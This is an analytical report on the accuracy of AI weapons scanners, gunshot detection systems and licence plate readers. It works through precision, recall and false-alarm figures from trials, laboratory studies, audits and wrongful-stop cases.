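*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) describes the Evolv Express as a scanner that uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of concealed objects. It works much like a metal detector, with software meant to distinguish weapons from other metal objects. Its error rates therefore can't be applied to video or gunshot detection. But the scanner is a useful check on the arithmetic because its operators can count everyone who walks through, while nobody can count all the harmless noises in a city.

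In 2024 New York police tried AI weapons scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days. Police reported 118 false positives in 2,749 scans, or 4.29%, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. The scans found 12 knives and no guns. If each knife came from a separate alert, precision was 12 out of 130 alerts, or 9%. It may have been lower, because passengers may carry tools such as pocket knives, and police declined to say whether the knives they found were illegal.

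A much larger trial took place earlier at Jacobi Medical Center, a public hospital in the Bronx. Hell Gate's *NYC Has Tried AI Weapons Scanners Before* (2024) reported the results, using records that the city's hospital system released on request. Over seven months in 2022, 194,000 people walked through the scanners and set off just over 50,000 alarms. About 43,800 of the alarms were false. Another 7,027 came from law enforcement officers, presumably because of their service weapons. Those detections were correct, but security staff didn't need a scanner to find the officers' guns. The remaining 295 alarms led to 24 guns, 139 knives and 132 other possible threats.

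| | Subway, 2024 | Jacobi hospital, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 2,749 | 194,000 |
| Share of people who triggered an alert | 4.7% | 26% |
| False alarms | 118 | about 43,800 |
| Guns found, excluding officers' | 0 | 24 |
| Knives found | 12 | 139 |
| Share of alerts that led to a weapon, excluding officers' | at most 9% | 0.6% |

The subway scanners raised far fewer false alarms per person than those at Jacobi, but that doesn't prove the technology had improved. The hospital's sensitivity settings are unknown, and its visitors may carry different things from subway riders. If the subway scanners were set to be less sensitive, they would also have missed more weapons. The difference still matters for forecasts. Daniel Schwarz of the New York Civil Liberties Union used the hospital's alarm rate to predict a million false alerts a day if the city scanned all four million daily subway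 riders. At the rate later measured in the subway, the number would be about 172,000, still far more than police could check.

Neither trial can show recall. In the subway, about 2,600 people walked through without an alert, and the published results report no search of them for missed weapons. The scanners found no guns, but if one rider in 10,000 carried a gun, there would be a 76% chance that none of the 2,749 people scanned had one, so even a perfect scanner would probably have found none. The Legal Aid Society called the trial "objectively a failure," while Evolv, according to FOX 5 NY's *Here's how many weapons the NYC subway scanner pilot program found*, believed that the scanners had deterred criminals. The gun count supports neither claim. Showing deterrence would require data on people who saw the scanner and turned away, and the police did not publish even the number of riders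 who refused a scan.

To measure recall, testers have to carry known weapons through the scanner. The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security did this with the Express. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reports that the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. It detected many types of gun every time, though Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, notes that it caught certain pistols only 92% of the time. These results may overstate the scanner's recall, since the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment.

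They do make it unlikely that the weapons found at Jacobi were, as Schwarz put it, "essentially a coincidence." A scanner that flagged a quarter of visitors at random would catch only a quarter of the weapons. But even at 92% recall, the alerts were weak evidence that a visitor was armed. An alert multiplies the odds that the target is present by the recall divided by the false alarm rate. At Jacobi, where about 23% of harmless visitors set off an alarm, that factor would be four. For the invented gunshot detector, it is 45.

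Evolv's *Spartanburg School District Five Reports Efficient Security Experience* (2026) reports that about 3,100 students a day pass through the scanners at Byrnes High School in South Carolina and that 90.7% of people trigger no alert, which leaves roughly 290 alerts a day. A separate bag scanner flagged 1.5% of more than 336,000 bags between October 2025 and March 2026, or about 5,000 bags. Evolv doesn't say how many weapons were found or missed, so nobody can calculate precision or recall. But nearly all the alerts must have been false unless hundreds of students came to school armed every day.

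### When a doubtful alert is worth answering

Supporters of these systems can reply that low precision is acceptable when a miss may cost a life. Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease, and Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out a rule for it. Let p be the probability that an alert is right, B the benefit of answering a true alert and C the cost of answering a false one. Answering brings an expected benefit of pB and an expected cost of (1 − p)C, so it is worthwhile when

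p > C / (B + C)

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the same rule as 1 / (1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating a healthy person. If answering a true alert does 50 times as much good as answering a false one does harm, any alert with more than a 2% chance of being right is worth answering. The invented detector meets that threshold in both cities, where its alerts are right 31% and 4.3% of the time. If the ratio is only 10, the threshold is 9%, and the detector falls short in the quieter city.

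So the reply is correct in principle, but it needs a large B. B is only the difference that responding makes, which is often smaller than the whole harm of a shooting. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example in which an untreated disease does 95 units of harm and a treated one still does 15, so B is 80. If treating a healthy person does 5 units of harm, the threshold for treatment is 5/85, or about 6%. If police reach a street corner after the gunman has fled and nobody is hurt, a correct alert may gain them only some shell casings. The benefit is far greater when staff stop a gun at a school entrance. *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) reports that police in Nashville arrested a student in March 2026 after a detector flagged a loaded handgun in a backpack.

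C depends mostly on what the responders do. Jacobi had about 148 false alarms for each weapon found, and 1,825 for each gun. If a bag check takes a minute, that is about 30 hours of checking per gun, which a hospital might reasonably accept. Stopping 1,825 innocent people at gunpoint to find one gun would be indefensible. The harm of a false alert includes the fear, humiliation and risk of injury to the person stopped, such as the student with the bag of chips at Kenwood High School. A quick first check, such as looking at the image, can be worthwhile at very low precision, but an armed response needs a much higher probability that the alert is correct, which earlier checks have to establish.

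Average precision can also make a low threshold look better than it is. In the satellite example, 19% of all alerts at the lower threshold were right, but only about one in 22 of the extra alerts it let through was right. Experts willing to check five images to find one wave might be wasting their time on those extra images. The rule therefore has to apply to the weakest alerts as well as to the average.

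Frequent false alarms can also reduce B. Axelsson cites research on power stations, factories and ships suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm when half its alerts are false. That research covered older industrial alarms, and security staff at a door may behave differently. But if they start letting people through despite alerts, a correct alert no longer brings the benefit that justified the false ones.

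The rule doesn't specify who should set the values of B and C. Djulbegovic and colleagues let the patient weigh the harms of treatment against those of the disease, which makes sense because the same patient bears both. With a weapon alert, the benefit goes mostly to the people nearby, while much of the harm falls on the person police stop by mistake. A police department that counts only its officers' time will set C too low and answer too many alerts.

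## Gunshot detection: from microphone to alert

In the minute before police receive a gunshot alert, software locates and classifies the sound and a reviewer checks the result. The alert's reliability depends on these steps. The published evidence is fairly good for location but weak for classification, which matters more for false alarms.

### What the microphone picks up

When a gun fires, hot gas bursts out of the barrel and produces a loud pressure pulse called the muzzle blast. A bullet traveling faster than sound also creates a shock wave along its path, heard as a sharp crack. *Deciphering GunType Hierarchy through Acoustic Analysis of Gunshot Recordings* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives typical durations of 3 to 5 milliseconds for the muzzle blast and 0.2 to 0.4 milliseconds for the shock wave. Shock waves are common with rifles but rare with 9-millimeter handguns, and subsonic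 ammunition produces none, so city systems rely on the muzzle blast.

On open ground, a gunshot's blast leaves a short, simple trace in the recording. In a city, the sound also reaches the microphone by bouncing off walls and bending around buildings, and these later arrivals can continue for several seconds, as Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment*. They all worked for ShotSpotter, now called SoundThinking.

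A sensor must find the exact start of a bang despite the echoes. Calhoun and colleagues' algorithm compares the loudness in the 50 milliseconds before and after each moment. It takes the biggest jump as the arrival time and discards jumps below a threshold. A longer window would trigger less often on echoes, but it would merge rapid shots, since an automatic weapon firing 950 rounds a minute leaves only 63 milliseconds between them.

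Steady background noise makes this step less sensitive. If a generator runs beside the sensor, the sound level before the shot is already high, so the same blast produces a smaller jump and may fall below the threshold. Sharp bangs from construction sites can also trigger the sensor.

Echoes can also trigger a detector. *A Distributed Microphone Network for Real-Time Gunshot Detection and Localization* (Wang, Mukhopadhyay and Alouini, 2026) describes a system built to detect poachers in wildlife reserves. In a one-minute recording of 32 bangs, made 248 meters from the source, an older method triggered up to three extra times on a single bang, while the new system triggered one extra time in the whole recording. The new system rejects sounds that resemble the previous bang and follow it within about 20 milliseconds. That covers echoes that travel up to 7 meters farther than the direct sound,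 but an echo from across a wide street usually takes longer.

### From arrival times to a position

Sound travels about 343 meters per second in air at 20°C. If a bang reaches sensor A 0.29 seconds before sensor B, the gun was about 100 meters closer to A. For a source at x, sensors at a and b, and speed of sound c, the arrival times satisfy

|x − b| − |x − a| = c(t_b − t_a)

The points that fit this equation form a curve called a hyperbola. A third sensor adds another curve, and the gun was fired where the curves cross. Sometimes they cross at two points, so Calhoun and colleagues analyzed only solutions with at least four sensors on a flat map.

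An echo that travels 25 meters farther than the direct sound arrives about 73 milliseconds later. Edgeworth's audit counted a location as wrong if it was off by more than 25 meters. The error caused by an echo depends on where the gun was relative to the sensors. If the gun was on the straight line between two sensors, a 73-millisecond delay at one of them moves the calculated point by 12.5 meters. If the gun was far outside the ring of sensors, the curves used to locate it cross at a narrow angle, and the same delay can move the point much farther. Sound also travels more slowly in cold air, so software that assumed 20°C on a freezing night would calculate a 500-meter difference in distance as 518 meters.

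ShotSpotter guards against echoes by installing more sensors than it needs to calculate a location. The software looks for the largest set of arrival times consistent with a single source, assuming the sound traveled in straight lines. Echoes reach each sensor by a different indirect path, so their arrival times rarely fit a single source. In the company's analysis, every accepted arrival was within 40 milliseconds of the predicted time, or about 14 meters of travel.

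Calhoun and colleagues tested the method with live fire in Pittsburgh, using three guns at nine positions. When six or more sensors contributed, the calculated position was within 15 meters of the gun for 96% of shots. This is good evidence, because the guns were real, the city is hilly and built up, and the company published the recordings and arrival times for others to check. But Pittsburgh had an unusually dense network, and the researchers chose the best of several algorithms using the same shots they used to calculate the 96% figure. The test measured only location, so it doesn't show whether the classifier would have recognized the shots as gunfire.

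The result may not hold where fewer sensors pick up the sound. According to the NYPD's policy on the system, *ShotSpotter* (2026), an incident goes to review when at least three sensors detect a gunshot-like sound. Three is the minimum needed to locate a sound on a flat map, so when only three sensors detect it, there is no extra arrival time to help show that one of the three came from an echo.

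### Too few working sensors

Networks typically have 15 to 20 sensors per square mile, according to the Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority, which puts neighboring sensors roughly 360 to 415 meters apart. Whether three of them pick up a shot depends on the buildings between them and the gun, and on whether the equipment works. In an invented example, each working sensor within range has an 80% chance of picking up a given shot, independently of the others:

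| Working sensors in range | Chance that at least three pick up the shot |
|---|---|
| 6 | 98% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 4 | 82% |
| 3 | 51% |

Losing one sensor out of six hardly matters, but losing one out of four cuts recall from 82% to 51%. A noisy road or a tall building can affect several sensors at once, so spare sensors probably help less than the table suggests. A broken microphone is also easy to overlook because a working one on a quiet street raises no alerts either, so somebody has to check the equipment separately.

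### Telling a gunshot from a firework

Most current research classifiers turn about a second of sound into a spectrogram, an image of the sound's energy at each pitch over time, which a neural network then scores. Fireworks, backfiring cars and helicopters can cause false alarms. A firecracker is hard to tell from a gun because it is also a small explosion, and city echoes can blur the remaining differences. The height of the source can help identify aerial fireworks, which burst far above the ground, though Calhoun and colleagues warn that height estimates become unstable when the sensors are all at similar elevations.

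Little is publicly known about how ShotSpotter's classifier works or how accurate it is by itself. It is also unclear whether the system should be called artificial intelligence. The New York police had stated that it does not use artificial intelligence or machine learning, but they removed the statement from their final policy after a public comment pointed out that the terms lack standard definitions. Outsiders have to rely on laboratory studies of other classifiers for evidence about the classification step.

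### Laboratory results from 2025 and 2026

The network in *AI-Telecommunications Synergy in Public Safety Systems Advancing Intelligent Law Enforcement* (Al-Ahbabi and Al-Raweshidy, 2025) identified 13 kinds of gun with 99.67% accuracy, the highest published score. Two researchers at Certus Innovations, a company in Albany, New York, recorded thousands of shots for *Certus Caliber Classification Gunshot Dataset (C3GD)* (Gurny and Quinn, 2026). They combined some of these recordings with other collections in *Exploring Feature Extraction Technique Parameters for Acoustic Gunshot Classification* (Gurny and Quinn, 2026).

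| Study | Recordings | Task | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, June 2025 | 3,459 gunshot clips from sound-effect libraries, Spotify and a university collection | gunshot or not | 20% of the clips | precision 82%, recall 91% |
| Al-Ahbabi and Al-Raweshidy, December 2025 | YouTube clips and firing-range recordings | 13 kinds of gun | 20% of the clips | accuracy 99.67% |
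| Gurny and Quinn, C3GD, June 2026 | 12,112 clips from two farms and a gravel pit | 18 calibers | split balanced by caliber | accuracy 98.35% |
| Gurny and Quinn, combined data, June 2026 | 22,306 clips from five datasets | 21 calibers | no separation by site described | accuracy up to 96.66% |
| Wang and colleagues, November 2026 | mostly rifle shots, plus other sounds from online libraries | gunshot or not | separate continuous audio | precision 86.9%, recall 81.9% |

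The three highest scores are for telling guns apart, not for telling gunshots from other noises, so they are almost useless for predicting false alarms on a street.

The 99.67% accuracy may also be inflated. Al-Ahbabi and Al-Raweshidy made altered copies of recordings of the guns their network often confused, by lowering the sound quality, adding noise and stretching the clips. They mixed these copies with the other recordings before splitting the data, so versions of one recording could end up in both the training and test sets. Because they altered only recordings of certain guns, the network could also have learned to recognize the alterations. With the altered copies, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 99.67%, and the F1 score for the M4 rifle rose from 10% to 100%. These gains are consistent with either problem but don't prove that either occurred.

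The C3GD results carry a similar risk. Gurny and Quinn recorded every session with at least five microphones and cut each shot from all the recordings, so their 12,112 clips probably come from fewer than 2,500 shots. They say they balanced the split by caliber, but don't say they kept all recordings of one shot together. Holding out one of their four recording sessions would have been a more demanding test.

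Wang and colleagues were more careful, splitting the original recordings before making altered copies and settling the software's configuration before testing it on separate audio. It detected 113 of 138 gunshots and raised 17 false alarms on 140 other sounds, a false alarm rate of 12%. Shah and colleagues' network flagged 14% of harmless clips. If only one loud noise in 100 were a gunshot, as in the invented city, about 6% of either detector's alerts would be real gunshots. Both studies report precision above 80% because gunshots made up a large share of their test sounds.

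### Recordings from other sources

Shah and colleagues also tried their software on audio from the web, which often contains music and background noise. The software's score for identifying the type of gun fell from 0.58 to 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They did not report the same comparison for the simpler task of telling whether a sound was a gunshot.

Al-Ahbabi and Al-Raweshidy tested their network on harmless sounds from a new source, the city noise collection UrbanSound8K. At a threshold that detected 95% of gunshots, the network also classified 27.3% of the street sounds as gunshots. After they trained it on 70% of the street clips, it classified none of the remaining 30% as gunshots.

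That improvement is probably smaller than it looks. All the street sounds came from one collection and all the gunshots from others, so the network could have learned to tell the collections apart, as a similar network did with license plate images. The street sounds included dogs, drills, car horns and sirens, but no fireworks or backfires, the sounds a city most needs the software to reject.

Poor results on web audio can understate how well a detector would work in a city. Gurny and Quinn found that many clips in one dataset drawn from YouTube had lost everything above 16 kilohertz, probably through compression, whereas their own recordings extend to 24 kilohertz. Part of the drop in performance on web clips may therefore come from damaged files, and recordings from a city's own microphones need not have that damage.

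None of the five studies reports recording gunfire on a city street. Gurny and Quinn deliberately chose open fields and say their data does not represent urban or indoor echoes. Wang and colleagues tested their location method outdoors by playing gunshots through a loudspeaker, which cannot reproduce a bullet's shock wave or how a real blast varies with direction. The Pittsburgh recordings contain real shots among buildings, but the company used them to study shot location. A city therefore can't use the laboratory work to estimate how often its detector will mistake a firework for a gun.

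An older study, *EDGAR* (Morsa, 2022), offers only an analogy to street microphones. It used a motion sensor mounted on the weapon to count shots for maintenance, and compared errors in validation with errors in new live fire. On one machine gun, the counting error rose from 0.20% in validation to 1.37% in live fire. On another, in automatic fire, it rose from 2% to 8%, while the error of rules written by firearms experts rose only from 0% to 1%. Morsa attributed the losses at least partly to distribution shift. The training data for the second gun came from a single weapon, and the live test used new ones. A street microphone also has to cope with distance, echoes and fireworks, so these figures can't predict its errors.

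### Under a minute to decide

ShotSpotter locates a shot within about 10 to 15 seconds, and the company aims to publish an alert within 60. That leaves a reviewer roughly 45 seconds. In New York, the audio clip contains the suspicious sound plus one second on either side. A clip that short may be enough to identify a clear series of shots, but it can leave out context, such as a fireworks display that began a minute earlier.

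Reviewers can overrule the software in either direction. The Associated Press article *Confidential document reveals key human role in gunshot tech* reports that they did so 10% of the time, by a 2021 company account. ShotSpotter told the AP that its reviewers are a positive check on the algorithm. They may well be, but the 10% figure doesn't measure how often they were right, though it does limit how many mistakes they can correct. If the software labels 100 sounds as gunfire and 30 of them are something else, reviewers who reverse only 10 decisions must let at least 20 false alarms through.

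A new city probably makes the reviewers' job harder, because its echoes and everyday noises are unfamiliar. Reviewers could learn from their mistakes if they knew what officers found at the scene. But when officers find no evidence either way, as with most alerts in New York, the reviewer can't tell whether the decision was correct.

### Gunfire that does not count

These systems aren't meant to catch every shot. The Illinois authority lists shots fired indoors, into cars, through a silencer or within inches of the victim as exceptions. Contracts may also exclude small-caliber rounds, which generally make a weaker blast. The exclusions are technically reasonable, since sensors high above the street can't be expected to pick up a muffled shot in a basement, but they raise the stated recall by leaving out the hardest cases.

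Suppose a city has 100 shootings, of which 20 are indoors, suppressed or otherwise excluded from the recall calculation. If the detector catches 72 of the other 80 and none of the excluded ones, its stated recall is 90%, but it has caught only 72% of all shootings. In general, if a share e of gunfire is excluded and the system catches none of it, recall for all gunfire is (1 − e) times the stated figure. Two cities with the same equipment and stated recall can therefore detect quite different shares of their shootings if more of the shootings in one happen indoors.

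The Illinois authority also says detection generally fails in areas with many tall buildings. This limitation concerns a location rather than a kind of shot. A city can accept that outdoor sensors won't detect shots inside apartments, but a city buying the system for a dense downtown needs to know the recall there.

Even for shots that do count, there is little time to investigate a miss. New York's sensors keep audio for 24 hours, and company staff can search it only if someone presents evidence of a missed gunshot. If police find casings two days later, nobody can use the recording to establish whether the microphones failed to pick up the shot or the software discarded it, because the audio is gone.

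## Plate readers: misread characters and outdated lists

Police can check a plate alert more easily than a gunshot alert, because the camera saves a photograph and an officer can look at the car. This also makes it easier to see why an alert was wrong. In Roseville, the usual cause was a misread plate. In Los Angeles, a review of two months of alerts found 161 in which the software had matched the plate correctly but the car was not stolen.

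### From photograph to alert

The software first has to find the plate, which may take up only a small part of the photograph. It then reads the characters and infers the state from the plate's design and any legible small print. It saves the reading with the time and place, compares it with the hot list and sends an alert if an entry matches. The California State Auditor points out that the saved readings also form an archive of past sightings.

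The effect of an error depends on where it occurs. If the software doesn't find the plate, a wanted car passes without a reading. If it gets one character wrong, it can miss a wanted car or mistake an innocent driver's plate for one on the list. If it gets the state wrong, a car can match a listed plate that has the same characters but was issued in another state. If the list is out of date, a correct reading can still produce a false alarm.

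### Similar characters, poor images and the wrong state

A single misread character can put an innocent driver in danger. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) lists a case in Toledo, Ohio, in which a Flock camera misread a 7 as a 2. Officers detained the driver at gunpoint, set their dog on him and jailed him for several hours. CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong* describes a lawsuit alleging that a camera in Española, New Mexico, misread a 2 as a 7 and that police handcuffed a 12-year-old whose sister was driving. In Morristown, Tennessee, the mix-up was between the letter O and a zero.

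Such pairs differ by a single stroke or curve, so a small defect in the image can make one character look like the other. Dirt and plate holders can cover part of a character, and glare can wash it out. A camera mounted high above the road sees the plate at a steep angle, which squashes the characters, and a distant camera captures each character in fewer pixels. The Bolivian reader described earlier recognized less than half as many characters at steep angles as it did nearly head-on.

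American plate designs make the task harder. If a state uses a fixed pattern, the software can rule out a letter O where only digits are allowed. But it has to identify the state first, and personalized plates follow no pattern. Temporary plates also cause errors. In Sedgwick County, Kansas, deputies detained a couple at gunpoint after a camera failed to distinguish a temporary plate from a permanent one.

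A plate reader can also get every character right and still match the wrong vehicle. In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, police ordered a mother and her family, including a six-year-old girl, out of their car at gunpoint and made them lie on hot pavement. Their Colorado plate had the same characters as the plate of a stolen motorcycle from Montana. The police chief said the system "reads the numbers and not the state," KVIA reported. Comparing the alert with the car would have shown that the stolen vehicle was a motorcycle. The city paid $1.9 million to settle the case in 2024.

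### Roseville's 1,011 misreads

The Roseville Police Department reviewed 1,427 alerts that Flock cameras generated in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 1,011 (71%) were misreads and 416 (29%) correctly matched a listed plate. The department's figures don't show how many of those 416 vehicles were still wanted, so the share of alerts that pointed to a wanted vehicle may be below 29%.

Internal emails obtained by Business Insider contain complaints about "blatant misreads" and vehicles the cameras missed, according to Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* (2026). The software kept confusing an 8 and a 9 on one resident's plate. Officers learned to ignore alerts for that car, and Jalopnik asks what would happen if somebody stole it.

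Flock attributes the misreads partly to a "particularly unique deployment". The city had asked for cameras that photograph only the backs of vehicles, so that they wouldn't capture faces. Flock says the hardware was also older and the cameras were higher and farther from traffic than it usually recommends. It says performance has since improved significantly, but the police department disputes this, according to Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026).

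Height and distance are plausible causes, since both make characters harder to read. The rear view is a weaker excuse, because many American cars have no front plate, so any plate reader must be able to read rear ones. Jalopnik also objects that Flock installs and maintains its own cameras, so it could have replaced or moved them. The explanation would be easy to test by comparing Roseville's misreads before and after the changes, or by comparing them with misreads from cameras in the recommended position. Without such a comparison, customers with standard installations can't assume that their alerts are much better.

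The city replies to critics that the 71% applies only to alerts and not to searches of the archive, and that no misread led to a stop or an arrest. It still uses the cameras and credits them with helping to solve crimes. The city is right that the figure applies only to alerts, because they are a small and unusual selection of all readings. But misreads affect searches too, since a car saved under the wrong characters won't turn up when a detective searches for the right ones. Techdirt reports that in at least two cases the cameras failed to produce a record of a suspect's vehicle when officers needed one. A Flock product manager wrote to the department that he was building a tool to detect missed cars automatically, so the company would not depend on customers to report them.

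### Chance matches with a long list

Flock's explanation may be right, but a misread share of 71% doesn't require unusually bad cameras. Take an invented network that makes a million readings and misreads 4% of plates. Its hot list contains 500,000 plates. The plates follow the pattern long used on California cars, with one digit from 1 to 9, three letters and three more digits, which allows 9 × 26³ × 10³, or about 158 million, combinations. If a misread is equally likely to produce any of them, one misread in 316 will match the list:

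false alerts = 1,000,000 × 0.04 × (500,000 / 158,000,000) ≈ 127

Suppose that 50 of the million readings are of wanted cars. The software reads 96% of plates correctly, so it produces 48 true alerts. The other 127 of the 175 alerts, or 73%, are misreads. Misreads outnumber true alerts because the false alarm rate in the earlier precision formula, though only about 0.013%, is higher than the base rate of 0.005%.

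| Change to the example | False alerts | True alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 127 | 48 | 27% |
| 1% of plates misread instead of 4% | 32 | 50 | 61% |
| 50,000 listed plates, still including all the wanted cars | 13 | 48 | 79% |
| 10 wanted cars instead of 50 | 127 | 10 | 7% |

A shorter list can therefore help more than a better camera. For instance, a police department could limit immediate alerts to plates listed in its own region. It would then miss some cars stolen far away, so the third row of the table shows the best case.

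Under the original assumptions, it would take about 8 million readings, or 11,000 a day over two years, to produce Roseville's 1,011 misread alerts. A few cameras on busy roads could record that many. The city's real misread rate and the length of its list may be quite different from those assumptions, so the cameras could still be at fault, but the 71% figure alone doesn't prove it.

Real misreads are systematic and usually change one character. Any plate of this pattern has 8 + 3 × 25 + 3 × 9 = 110 neighbors that differ from it in exactly one place. With one plate in 316 on the list, about 29% of all plates would have at least one listed neighbor. Most of these cars never trigger an alert, because the camera would have to misread the plate as a listed one. But a camera can regularly make that mistake with a particular car, as it did with the Roseville resident's. A car that passes twice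 a day and is misread the same way each time would trigger 730 alerts a year. Roseville's figures count alerts rather than cars, so a few plates may account for many of the 1,011.

### What Flock's accuracy claims count

Flock claims to capture 93 of every 100 plates accurately, counting whole plates. It has also said that in optimal conditions its cameras correctly read more than 96% of license plate characters, which is a much weaker claim than reading 96% of plates correctly. On 100 plates of seven characters each, 96% accuracy leaves 28 of the 700 characters wrong. The share of plates read entirely correctly could then be anywhere from 72%, if each error is on a different plate, to 96%, if the errors are all on four plates.

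At other times the company has claimed 99%. If that figure also refers to characters, between 93% and 99% of plates would be read entirely correctly, so it could describe the same cameras as the 93% claim. Hughes (2026), in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras*, takes it as the accuracy for vehicles and calculates that 20 billion scans a month would still include 200 million mistakes. The arithmetic is correct, but most of those mistakes would match nothing on a hot list and cause no alert. The risk to innocent drivers depends on how many mistakes do match, which none of these percentages measures.

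### Partial plates and extra entries

Reading plates more accurately also can't prevent false alerts caused by incomplete list entries. In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, detained a car reviewer and his wife in a store parking lot after tracking their borrowed Range Rover for days. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, quotes the driver's account. A Los Angeles dealer had reported the theft of New Jersey plates numbered 34 03 DTM, with the 03 in smaller type. Whoever entered the plate left out the small digits, so the list contained only 34 DTM. The reviewer's plate was 34 10 DTM.

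The driver believed the software had failed to register the small digits. A Flock representative said the software would have sent the alert even if those digits had been full size, because it searches for the listed characters and doesn't check whether there are others. The representative said police want it to work this way because they sometimes have only part of a plate. The Institute for Justice lists the stop as a misread, but by Flock's account a correct reading would also have triggered the alert.

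An entry without the two digits matches all 100 plates from 34 00 DTM to 34 99 DTM. The manufacturer, Jaguar Land Rover, uses plates of this type on many of the cars it lends to journalists, and a Plymouth officer said police were tracking four others around Minnesota that week. Flock says it trains officers to compare the whole plate with the entry. That comparison would have revealed the difference. Plymouth police also had days to call Los Angeles, which could have supplied the missing digits.

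Partial entries can be useful when a witness remembers only half a plate, but they quickly add false alerts. If the invented hot list above also included 50 entries with two missing digits each, those entries would match 5,000 plates. With plates spread evenly, a million readings would produce about 32 more false alerts, even if the software never misread a character.

Officers sometimes enter several versions of a plate, partly to allow for misreads, which creates a similar problem. If three characters are doubtful and each has two possible readings, the officer needs eight entries to cover every possibility. At most one is the wanted plate, and the others may belong to other drivers. Like a lower alert threshold, this catches more wanted cars but also causes more false alarms.

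### Correct matches with outdated lists in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covers August and September 2025, when the police department's plate readers made 210,568,103 readings. Motorola and Flock supply the cameras on poles, Motorola also supplies 140 on the roofs of police cars, and Axon supplies those inside about 1,500 police cars. Only the Axon software lets officers record what they did about an alert, so all the recorded outcomes come from the cameras inside the cars.

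| Result from Axon in-car cameras | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts, including duplicates | about 50,180 |
| Different plates | 5,911 |
| "No action taken", chosen or by default | 4,575 |
| Plate confirmed, but recorded action inaccurate | 1,182 |
| Stolen vehicles recovered | 337 |
| Plate matched correctly, vehicle not stolen | 161 |

The inspector general describes the data as incomplete. Officers can choose only one action from a menu, and if they choose none, the software records "no action taken". When several police cars go to the same scene, each can receive an alert for the same plate, and their crews can record different results. The last four rows of the table add up to 6,255, more than the number of plates, so some plates must appear in more than one row. The records also leave out what officers did after alerts from roof cameras.

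News reports drew firmer conclusions than these data allow. Straight Arrow's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* attributed the 161 false positives to Flock's software and gave it a "32.3% error rate." But the alerts came from Axon cameras, and the lists came from the California Department of Justice, the Los Angeles police and the county sheriff. The mix-up is understandable because officers search Axon's plate data through Flock's application, and the police let their Flock agreement lapse just as the review came out. The department's chief information officer cited unresolved concerns about data, privacy, security and sharing as the reason for letting it lapse.

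The 32.3%, which also does not appear in the review, is the 161 vehicles that were not stolen divided by 498, the sum of those 161 and the 337 recovered. This leaves out thousands of alerts with no recorded action, some of which may have been for stolen cars that officers were too busy to follow. Dividing by all 5,911 plates would give 2.7%, which is no better as an error rate because nobody established whether most of those cars were stolen. The review gives no count of misreads, so its results can't be compared with Roseville's 71%.

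404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reported that police had pulled over 161 innocent people. The inspector general found only that "subsequent investigations" had shown the cars weren't stolen. Some of these investigations may have been record checks without a stop.

The 161 cases are still good evidence that accurate reading isn't enough. According to 404 Media, the Los Angeles police responded to the review by saying that such cases generally result from late updates outside their control, for example when another police force or an owner is slow to clear a recovered car. The way the lists work makes late updates likely. An entry in the state database stays until the agency that made it removes it, and the sheriff's entries have no expiration date. Entries that the Los Angeles police add by hand to their own list expire after three days, which limits outdated alerts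 but also drops cars that are still missing.

The alert doesn't immediately show officers why a plate is on the list, so they have to look up the reason on their car's computer. The department's policy requires them only to "attempt" to verify an alert before a stop. An outdated entry can therefore lead to a high-risk stop, in which officers typically call for backup, draw their weapons and order people out of the car. Of the 68 stops that led to arrests, 46 involved these tactics.

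### Wrongful stops and the checks that police skipped

The Institute for Justice counted at least 27 cases since 2018 in which errors involving fixed plate readers affected innocent people, and its online list has since grown to 37 entries. Machine errors caused about a third of the original cases, and human errors such as wrong entries and misinterpreted data caused the rest. Officers pointed guns at people in nearly two-thirds of the original cases before discovering the mistake. The cases come from news reports and court records, which probably miss many stops that drew less attention, so the tally isn't a measure of how often plate alerts are wrong. Oak Park, Illinois, has published more systematic figures, which show that in a typical reporting period, a third or more of the stops prompted by Flock alerts ended with police releasing the driver because of data problems.

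A misread plate led police to stop a couple in Sherwood, Arkansas, in February 2026. *Flock Camera Alerts Lead to Armed Stops of Innocent Drivers, Records Show* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the plate of a stolen vehicle ended in Y, while the plate on the couple's black Tahoe ended in X. A dispatcher had linked the plate to a theft in Little Rock, and officers handcuffed both adults, whose six-week-old baby was in the back. According to Carscoops, a dispatcher reported only after this that there was no record against the Tahoe's plate. The first check had probably used the plate number from the alert, which would only have confirmed that the other vehicle was stolen. In Roseville, an officer has to read the physical plate and verify it with dispatch before a stop, which would have exposed the wrong letter.

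Officers also have to act on the result of verification. In Gunnison, Colorado, an officer stopped a mother and two teenagers at gunpoint after a license plate misread, although dispatch had twice reported that the car wasn't stolen, according to Focal News' *Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint* (2026). The department later apologized and stopped responding to Flock alerts.

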